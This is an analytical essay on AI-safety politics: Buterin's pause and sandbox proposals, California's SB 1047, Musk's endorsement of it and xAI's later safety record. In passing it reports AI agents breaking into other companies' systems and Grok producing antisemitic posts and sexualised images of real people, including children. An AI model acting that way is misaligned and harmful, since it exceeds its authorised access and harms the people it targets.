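In July 2026 Buterin wrote on X that he was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (*Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance*, 2026). He wanted people who disagree about AI to settle in advance which warning signs would show that it had become too dangerous, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. This is a sensible way to get sceptics to commit, because they can agree on the signs while expecting never to see them. But these signs would appear only after AI had done a lot of damage.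 A superintelligence that planned carefully might give no such warning, so the list would also need to include tests of what AI systems can do, run before their release.

That autumn, safety advocates were arguing about what AI company employees should do if they believe their company's work might kill everyone. Some recommended SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which means resigning and publicly explaining why. Scott Alexander objected because he wanted to leave room for "Plan C", in which companies that care about safety would get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI becomes really dangerous, they would pause, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

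Buterin has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, but he strongly disagreed with him. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he drew on an essay from the 2010s in which Alexander praised "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for people who are right. Logical argument is asymmetric, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because any company that considers itself the good one can follow it. If several do, each may see the others' progress as a threat, and the plan turns into another race, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

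The industry's history supports Buterin, since OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a safer alternative to the companies already in the race. But his argument doesn't show what would happen if careful researchers resigned and careless ones stayed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sides with those who want people to stop, but notes that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences are smaller than they look. Buterin and Alexander could both accept an arrangement in which everyone stopped together, but they disagree about what a careful company should do without one.

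Buterin also proposed a "transparent sandbox", which would keep parts of an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in different countries. No single organisation would then control the whole model. Like the three signatures in his 2025 proposal, the sandbox depends on cooperation between governments that distrust each other.

Buterin has more sympathy than many safety advocates for companies that publish their models' weights, including Chinese ones. He fears that without open models, most of the world will depend on a few American companies, and he argues that these companies' plans for sharing the wealth from AI give people abroad no enforceable claim to it, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He also thinks open models would give more people the tools to defend themselves.

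That last claim may soon be put to a hard test. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, nevertheless signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". If hackers and defenders get the same model at the same time, hackers can use it immediately, while a hospital may take months to repair its old software. Defenders would do better if they got the model first, but someone would have to hold it back for a while and decide who counts as a defender.

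Open weights could also undermine Buterin's switch. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If a company published a dangerously capable model before the pause began, people could keep running it on the 1–10% of computing power that the switch leaves available. For both proposals to work, companies would have to stop publishing their most capable models before the world needed the switch, and Buterin has not said who should tell them when to stop.

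## Support against one's own interest: Elon Musk and SB 1047

Buterin didn't say who should decide when AI companies must stop. Under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, the companies would have decided first, but the state's attorney general could have sued any that judged carelessly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk endorsed it, although it would soon have covered his own company, xAI. People rarely ask the government to regulate their own business, so this looks like stronger support than a grant or a signature. How strong it was depends on what he stood to lose and gain.

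### Which models the bill covered

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Companies would have calculated that cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, even if they owned their chips.

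Suppose a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, roughly what developers got from the best chips of 2024. It would do 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. The table shows three invented models near the threshold.

| Model | Operations | Price per chip-hour | Computing cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
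| A | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $2.00 | $153 million | Yes |
| B | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | $2.00 | $125 million | No, too few operations |
| C | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $1.25 | $95 million | No, too cheap |

Models A and B would probably be about equally dangerous, but only A's developer would have had any duties. Model C is the same as A, except that its developer waited until chips were cheaper. From 2027 a state agency was to reset the threshold for operations every year, but it couldn't change the $100 million threshold, which would rise only with inflation. As computing got cheaper, the law would therefore eventually have stopped covering a model of any given size.

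Developers often adapt a finished model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Under SB 1047, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. A startup that spent less would not have counted as a developer.

### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a company would have had to protect it against theft and be able to promptly shut down every copy under the company's control, but not copies others had downloaded. The company would also have needed a written safety plan that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It would have had to publish the plan, minus trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, and show the attorney general the full text on request.

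The bill required the company to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This mostly meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI that acted with little supervision, if its actions would be a crime if a person did them. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not release the model or put it to use. The bill did not address bias, job losses or deepfakes.

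From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or an AI acting without a user's request in a way that made critical harm more likely. OpenAI's July 2026 accident, in which its agents broke into other companies' systems, would probably have qualified.

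SB 1047 would have barred companies from stopping or punishing employees who tried to warn the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner about a dangerous model. The protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and it would have applied even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill. It may have been one of the bill's most useful parts, because an outside auditor who visits once a year will miss things that the staff know.

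The attorney general could have sued a company for damages and asked a court to order it to stop. The bill also allowed fines of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For Model A, those limits would have been about $15 million and $46 million. These are small sums for a company that can afford to train such a model, so damages and court orders would have mattered more.

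### What the August amendments removed

Wiener weakened the bill considerably in August 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), he removed a penalty for perjury and changed the legal standard for developers. Under the earlier text, executives could have faced criminal charges for lying to the state about a model's safety, and developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. The final bill required "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in ordinary negligence cases.

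Wiener also dropped plans for a new state agency to oversee the largest models. An existing agency would have taken over some of its work, and a nine-member board would have approved the regulations. He narrowed the attorney general's power to act before anyone had been hurt, and added the $10 million threshold to reassure startups that adapt other companies' models. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

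By the time Musk took a position, the bill no longer exposed executives to prison and required only reasonable care. An endorsement in June would have been better evidence that he was willing to accept strict rules.

### "A tough call"

On Monday 26 August 2024, Musk wrote on X that, all things considered, California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He called this "a tough call" that would "make some people upset". He said he had advocated regulating AI for over 20 years, just as governments regulate any other product that could endanger the public. Hetzner (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that the legislative session ended that week, so the bill had to pass within days.

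The Assembly, the lower house, passed the bill two days after the post. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the vote as 49 to 15, a figure many later accounts repeat. The official record, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), is 48 to 16, while Fortune (2024) reported 41 to 9. The counts probably differ because members may add or change their votes later the same day.

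Most of the industry's biggest names opposed the bill. Five days before Musk's post, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with threats such as biological weapons because it has the experts and the intelligence agencies, and that companies might leave California. It also cited Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, who had joined other California members of Congress in opposing the bill. Some of them had already urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it passed. Google and Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also opposed the bill.

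OpenAI had a point about federal rules, which would spare companies from following a different law in every state. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle it, but said Congress had a "very poor record" of regulating technology. He also said OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. That is roughly right, because OpenAI objected in the letter to California enforcing safety plans and setting up a board, but not to what the plans had to contain.

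Meta had a more specific reason to object, because it publishes the weights of its models. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote in July that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". This was an exaggeration, since Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the threshold. But Meta expected to build bigger models, and a company that publishes a model can't easily control what others do with it. Meta repeated its opposition after the Assembly vote, according to CalMatters (2024).

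### Musk's record before the endorsement

The claim about 20 years is hard to check, since Musk's well-known warnings about AI begin in 2014. That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" and that there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. In July 2017 he told American state governors that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate before something went wrong.

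In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which passed the money on to researchers through a grant competition. At the end of that year he helped found OpenAI, which he left in early 2018 after a disagreement over its direction.

Musk's signature on the pause letter of March 2023 is harder to separate from his business interests. He announced xAI less than four months after the letter came out, and Nevada business records show that the company already existed on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter. The proposed six-month pause applied only to systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. xAI had no model anywhere near that, so the pause would not have held it back and would have given it time to catch up. That doesn't prove that Musk signed in bad faith. He had been warning about AI for years, and xAI needed much longer than six months to match the leaders.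 But because his convictions and his business interests both favored a pause, it is impossible to tell from his signature which of them mattered to him.

Musk's views on effective altruism do little to explain his support for the bill either. In 2022 he praised William MacAskill's book, not the movement. After FTX collapsed he wrote that Sam Bankman-Fried had set off his "bs detector", but that was a judgement on one man. He did have a personal link to the safety groups through Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and had advised xAI since its launch. The center's political arm was one of SB 1047's sponsors, and Hendrycks may well have drawn Musk's attention to the bill or persuaded him to support it.

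### What counts as against one's interest

A person supports a rule against their own interest if they expect it to leave them worse off and support it anyway. Such support is good evidence of sincerity. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements that were damaging to the person who made them, because people seldom invent things that hurt themselves.

A rule that costs a company money may still leave it better off if it costs rivals more. Suppose SB 1047 had cost xAI $20 million a year and OpenAI $60 million. xAI would have lost money but gained ground on its main rival, and Musk might have thought that worthwhile. Judging whether he acted against his interest therefore requires comparing the bill's costs to xAI with its costs to rivals.

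It also matters whether the endorsement could change the outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that Musk's post made the law one percentage point more likely to pass, and that the law would have cost xAI $20 million a year. The post's expected cost to xAI would then be $200,000 a year. Supporting an expensive rule has little expected cost if the supporter thinks it will fail, or will pass regardless of what they say.

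Finally, somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone has an interest in preventing that, but this interest should not count because everyone shares it. If it counted, nobody could ever support a safety law against their own interest.

### Conviction

If Musk acted from conviction, he would probably have asked for regulation before he could gain from it, accepted rules that bound his own company, and been willing to annoy his allies. His record fits this quite well. When he spoke to the governors in 2017, he was still co-chairman of OpenAI, so the rules he wanted would have applied to his own laboratory.

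SB 1047 would have applied to xAI too. Hetzner notes that xAI had just opened a supercomputer in Memphis, which Musk said contained 100,000 of the best chips. At the speed assumed in the table, a cluster of that size would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days and cost $139 million at cloud prices. Any serious attempt to catch up with OpenAI would therefore have produced a covered model. Musk had announced in July that he was moving the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but moving xAI as well would not have exempted it. Wiener held that the law would apply to every developer doing business in California.

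Musk was also right that some people would be upset. Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned hard against the bill, had invested in xAI's $6 billion funding round three months earlier. Its two founders, like Musk, had publicly backed Donald Trump that summer. Musk had little reason to oppose an investor and political ally over a state bill unless he cared about AI safety or wanted to embarrass someone else.

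The timing fits less well. The bill had been before the legislature for more than six months when Musk spoke up, and he could have helped more earlier, when Wiener was under pressure to weaken it. It is also odd that someone who had wanted regulation for 20 years found a modest bill a tough call. He may have distrusted California's government, which he criticised constantly, or worried about bad drafting. Either would be compatible with sincere fear of AI, but would suggest that his commitment to regulation was more conditional than his post implied.

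### Advantage over OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and sued again on 5 August, three weeks before he endorsed the bill. OpenAI then opposed the bill in a letter. By supporting it, Musk could make OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission, seem to care less about safety than he did.

But the bill probably wouldn't have given Musk's xAI a commercial advantage over OpenAI. The thresholds were the same for both companies, and OpenAI already had a written safety framework and staff who tested its models for dangerous abilities. xAI was a year old and would have had to build most of this while trying to catch up. Such rules usually favour established companies, which is why many of the bill's critics called it regulatory capture. It would be strange for a newcomer to support the bill in order to hurt the market leader, and for the market leader to oppose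 it.

OpenAI may have had more to lose from SB 1047 than xAI for the first year or so, because it had more customers and would release covered models sooner. But Meta probably had more to fear than either company because its models were open, so supporting the bill to hurt OpenAI would probably have hurt Meta more.

A desire to embarrass OpenAI is a more plausible motive than a plan to hinder it, but Musk would probably then have named the company in his post, and he didn't. He was seldom so restrained about OpenAI. Rivalry also can't explain why he called for regulation while he was helping to run OpenAI. It may have made his decision to support the bill easier, or influenced when he made it.

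### Low cost

The remaining possibility is that Musk supported the bill because it required so little of xAI. Consistent with this, most of its requirements were things xAI had already promised or would have done anyway, and Musk waited until the strictest parts were gone. In May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, xAI and 15 other companies had promised to publish safety plans for their most advanced models and to hold back any whose risks they couldn't control. Wiener's office described SB 1047 as a "light touch" measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The audits and fines would not have begun until January 2026.

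Endorsing the bill also took little effort and committed Musk to little. He wrote one post, in which the word "probably" left him room to change his mind. He is not known to have testified for the bill, spent money on it or lobbied the governor.

But low compliance costs can't fully explain Musk's support, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had made the same promises in Seoul and still opposed the bill. If anything, they were better prepared to comply. Someone who already favours regulation might act on that view because complying would cost little, but the low cost isn't a reason to favour regulation.

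The opponents' behaviour also suggests that the bill Musk endorsed would have placed more than a negligible burden on xAI. A company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, whereas SB 1047 would have brought in auditors, protected employees who talked to the state, and let a court order the company to stop. These measures would have been a light burden only if xAI took its safety plan seriously, and a heavy one otherwise.

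Musk probably endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024 because he had wanted some regulation of AI for at least ten years and the bill had become mild enough for xAI to accept. His dispute with OpenAI probably added to the bill's appeal. The endorsement was against his interest in a narrow sense, since xAI would have been freer without the law and one of his investors was fighting it. But it is weak evidence of how he would behave if safety rules seriously threatened xAI's chances of catching up.

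### Whether the post changed the vote

Supporters were delighted to have Musk because opponents had portrayed the bill as the work of people who disliked technology, a charge that was hard to make against him. There is no evidence that he changed any votes. The bill had been winning comfortably for months. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that the state Senate passed it by 32 to 1 in May, and that three Assembly committees then approved it by 8 to 0, 9 to 1 and 11 to 3, the last on 15 August.

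SB 1047 got 48 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, seven more than it needed. Without Musk's support, it would have failed only if at least eight of those members had voted for it because of him. If he persuaded anyone, it should have been Republicans, who had more reason than Democrats to listen to a new Trump supporter. But only two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted for the bill, and nine voted against it. Seven Democrats also voted no, and 15 members didn't vote.

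Opposition grew during the summer. When the bill returned to the Senate on 29 August for approval of the amendments, it passed by 30 to 9. Without Musk's endorsement, a few more members might have withdrawn their support, but the margin was wide enough that he is unlikely to have decided the result.

### Newsom's veto

Musk's support was unlikely to sway Governor Newsom, because the two had quarrelled publicly that summer, partly over Musk's move to Texas. Pelosi, a Democrat like Newsom, was a much more useful ally for the bill's opponents. Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, the day before the deadline. His message to the Senate doesn't mention any of the bill's supporters or opponents.

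Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on how people used a model. A company would have had the same duties whether its model helped to run a power station or answered trivial questions. He wanted regulation to be easy to adapt and based on evidence about how AI was developing.

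Although he vetoed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be necessary if Congress did nothing. He added that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

The objection about size has held up quite well. The law would not have covered the cheap DeepSeek model that Buterin later cited, and no regulator could have changed that, because the $100 million condition was fixed in the statute. But few of the people who had urged Newsom to veto the bill wanted it to cover small models too. They had mostly complained that it might burden startups, and Wiener had set the thresholds high to reassure them.

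The objection about use is weaker. It makes sense for an AI that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, where the danger depends on the setting. But SB 1047 addressed a different kind of danger, such as a general-purpose chatbot that might help a terrorist make a biological weapon. A terrorist won't follow rules about use, so the best place to prevent this is in the model itself, before its release.

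Wiener answered the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said that Newsom was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that he would have welcomed these suggestions while there was still time to change it. This is a fair complaint, since the bill had been public for almost eight months. It also suggests that Newsom had reasons beyond those he stated. Newsom begins his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and several of the largest had told him they didn't want the law.

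The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it never tried. The bill had passed the Senate with three votes more than two-thirds, but had fallen six short of that margin in the Assembly.

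## Consistency: what Musk did after the endorsement

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so xAI never had to comply with the bill Musk had endorsed. His later actions are therefore better evidence of his commitment than his endorsement. If he still held the same view, he would probably have backed similar rules when legislators proposed them, had xAI voluntarily do most of what the bill would have required, and accepted some delay or lost revenue as a result. Failing to do so wouldn't prove that he was insincere in 2024, since he could have changed his mind, but it would mean that safety advocates can't rely on him.

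### Which rules he backed

SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047, passed in California in 2025 and was the obvious test of Musk's consistency. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so supporters of the stricter bill had little reason to object. Anthropic supported it and several technology trade groups opposed it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Neither Musk nor xAI is known to have taken a public position. In a framework dated 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, xAI (2025) stated that it complied.

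xAI went further in Europe. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. In mid-2025 xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which asks for more than SB 53 does. It refused to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, and complained that parts of the EU's rules were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign any of it. This is the best evidence that Musk's company still accepted some outside rules on catastrophic risk.

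However, xAI has also sued to block three state AI laws:

- **California** requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train their models on. xAI argues that this exposes trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech, although Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. A federal court refused to suspend it, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.
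- **Colorado** passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that leads to unfair decisions about people because of characteristics such as race or sex. xAI sued in April 2026, saying that the law would force its chatbot, Grok, to reflect the state's views on diversity. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. By July Colorado had repealed the law, as Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports.
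- **Minnesota** banned "nudification" tools, which add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

None of these laws deals with catastrophes, so Musk could consistently oppose all three and still want rules against AI-designed plagues. But some of xAI's arguments apply much more widely. Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI complained in the Colorado case that "a patchwork" of state rules hampers innovation. OpenAI had used much the same argument against SB 1047. And if the courts agree with xAI that a state can't make developers describe their training data, other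 companies will probably try that argument against laws that make them publish safety plans.

These suits also helped the federal campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The department joined the Colorado case, and *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also filed in support of xAI in Minnesota. Musk is not known to have lobbied for a federal law overriding state ones, but his company gave the administration two of its test cases.

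Musk has been less willing than Tallinn to support an outright ban. He didn't sign the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and he isn't known to have endorsed any of the binding pauses or bans proposed in 2026.

### What xAI does without being forced

In Seoul in 2024, xAI had promised to publish a safety plan. xAI (2025) released a draft the following February, but it covered only models "not currently in development". The company said it would update the draft within three months but took six. In the meantime, in July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the Seoul promises also included openness about risk assessments, and got no answer when it asked xAI whether a safety report existed.

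SB 1047 would have been in force by then. By outside estimates, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the bill's threshold. Under the bill, xAI could not lawfully have released the model without a written safety plan and an assessment of whether it could cause critical harm. The company may have tested the model privately, but the bill would have let the attorney general check whether it had.

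xAI's August 2025 framework included numerical limits, which the company said it "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). The limits were not very strict. On one honesty test, a model could qualify for release if it lied in just under half of the cases.

The current version, which xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June 2026, is much fuller. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, using the categories of the EU code. xAI promises a complete risk assessment at least once a year and says it will develop or release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", a standard it sets itself. It also calls the exact scenarios for losing control of AI "speculative", which is fair as a statement about details but somewhat dismissive for a company whose founder has warned about such scenarios for a decade.

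In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies and gave xAI an F, down from a D six months earlier. It fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no procedure that linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release. No company did well (Anthropic came first with a C+), and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grade doesn't reflect the new framework. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers could have missed some internal work. They had no obvious prejudice against Musk. He was an early donor to the institute, and one of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was a witness for his side in the OpenAI trial that spring.

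| What SB 1047 would have required | What xAI has done |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Draft only until August 2025; a full framework since |
| Assess each model before release, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk remains | Published no tests when it launched Grok 4; now promises to release only models with "acceptable" risks |
| Be able to shut down every copy it controls | Says it "may" temporarily shut down a dangerous system |
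| Hire an independent auditor every year | No known audit |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Promises to report whatever the law requires, by the legal deadline |

xAI is closest to the bill's standard where it only has to write a document, and furthest from it where outsiders would check its work. The timing also suggests that legal deadlines did more than Musk's convictions to improve the framework. The December 2025 version came out the day before SB 53 took effect, and the June 2026 version came out as a European deadline approached.

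### Grok's failures and the regulators

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and drew attention to people's Jewish surnames (KUNC, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, 2026). xAI had recently told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The company apologised and removed that instruction, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the "MechaHitler" posts.

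A more harmful episode began at the end of that year, when users of X found that Grok would undress people in photographs. *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made three million sexualised images in about ten days, roughly 23,000 of them depicting children. The group extrapolated from a sample, so the true figures could be quite different, but nobody disputes that there were many. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers and then said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes.

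On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia, both Democrats, sued Musk's companies. They allege that the companies built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026) and promoted X and Grok as safe while failing to block child exploitation (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

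None of this would have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047, which didn't address deepfakes, but the incidents still seem relevant to whether Musk kept faith with the bill. A company that can't stop its chatbot from praising Hitler, or takes weeks to stop it from undressing strangers, probably doesn't have the controls to stop a terrorist either. The incidents are also evidence of how much xAI would give up for safety. Refusing to make nude pictures of real people would have lost it some customers and a little of its reputation for irreverence, a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model. Yet seven months after the scandal, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban in court. Its objection that the ban covers some lawful images may be correct, but a company eager to show that it accepted limits would have challenged a different law.

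xAI has also resisted rules that slow down its construction. Daly and Condon (2026), in *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*, report that the civil rights group NAACP sued it for running dozens of gas turbines without a permit, to power a $20 billion data centre in Mississippi. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that the state had decided no permit was necessary. This is a dispute about air pollution and not about AI risk, but it hardly suggests a company that is content to arrive later.

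### The suit against OpenAI

Musk's most expensive effort in the name of safety was his lawsuit against OpenAI. He had given OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had taken the money for a charity that would develop AI to benefit everyone, then turned the charity into a business to benefit themselves. In November 2024 he asked the court to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, calling his claim of irreparable harm "a stretch," but let parts of the case go to trial.

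OpenAI changed its plans before the trial. In May 2025 it said its nonprofit would keep control, and in October it created a for-profit company in which the nonprofit held 26%. Musk continued the suit, seeking up to $134 billion. In April 2026 he asked the court to award any damages to the nonprofit and to remove Altman from its board.

The jury decided against Musk on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial. It found that he had sued too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (The Decoder, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal.

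The suit can reasonably be defended on safety grounds. A nonprofit that controls an AI company can, in theory, put caution before profit, and some safety groups filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the conversion. He also asked for the damages to go to the charity, which gave up the most obvious personal gain. The suit may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to leave the nonprofit in control, though OpenAI was also negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block the conversion. California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's case.

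OpenAI's lawyers argued that the suit was a tactic to slow down a competitor, which Musk denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed*. Much of the evidence supports them:

- In early 2018 Musk himself had wanted to run OpenAI, by owning most of a new for-profit arm or by making it part of Tesla. His objection to a for-profit OpenAI seems to have depended on who ran it.
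- In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI refused.
- xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. It had given up that status by May 2024, between his first and second suits against OpenAI.
- At the trial he admitted that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok.

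His companies have sued OpenAI over purely commercial matters too. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Another suit accuses Apple and OpenAI of breaking competition law by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. Musk's side settled with Apple that September but is still suing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*.

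Musk may well have felt cheated over his donations, but he probably brought the suit more out of rivalry and personal grievance than concern for safety. xAI dropped its own binding public mission, which Musk could have kept if he mainly wanted AI companies to have one.

### "Enjoy the ride"

In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, which went public in June. Investors valued it at more than $2 trillion, and he became the first trillionaire. A slower AI race would now affect many more shareholders than it would have in 2024. SpaceX also supplies computing power to Anthropic, so it earns money from a competitor's growth as well as from its own models.

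Musk still says that AI is dangerous, but he now draws a different conclusion from it. In 2018 he called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and as late as March 2025 he put the chance that it would wipe out humanity at 10–20%. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he said that he saw no way to stop AI's momentum, and that even if there were a stop button, people perhaps shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. Asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of exploding, he said yes, and that his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride". IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026) gives a detailed account of the interview. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) points out that he recorded it the day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into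 another company's systems.

The rocket answer leaves out the main objection, which is that a rocket's passengers chose to board it, while most of the people AI might kill have had no say in whether companies build it.

Musk did make one practical proposal, suggesting to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that the heads of the leading AI companies hold regular calls about safety and cybersecurity so that competitors could keep an eye on each other. The calls could be useful when something goes wrong, but participants could ignore what they heard, and the public would have no way of knowing. The law Musk had endorsed in 2024, by contrast, included auditors and penalties.

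Two months later he seemed to change direction again. When Amodei called in September for AI companies to slow down, Musk and Altman both backed him (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk's entire comment was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). The two positions are compatible if he thinks nobody can stop AI but companies could slow it down. However, he didn't announce any delay at xAI, which stood to gain ground from a slowdown, as it would have from the pause he backed in 2023.

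### Whether a careful builder has to compete

Musk's defenders can accept most of this record and still argue that he is acting on his fears. If nobody can stop AI, as he believes, then refusing to build it only leaves it to others. He doesn't expect people to control AI for much longer, because he thinks it conceited to believe they could control something far more intelligent than themselves. The AI's values are therefore what matters, and only a company at the frontier can give the most powerful systems their values. xAI's stated aim is to make AI "maximally truth-seeking". A company at the frontier also has a say in any agreement between the leading developers, and Hassabis has more reason to take Musk's call than if Musk only gave money to charities. On this view, xAI must fight state laws in court and build data centres quickly to stay in the race.

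This argument resembles the case for investing in Anthropic and has the same weakness, since another competitor gives all the others a reason to hurry. Musk helped found OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google, then founded xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI. In August 2026 he was still explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) found his explanation impossible to follow.

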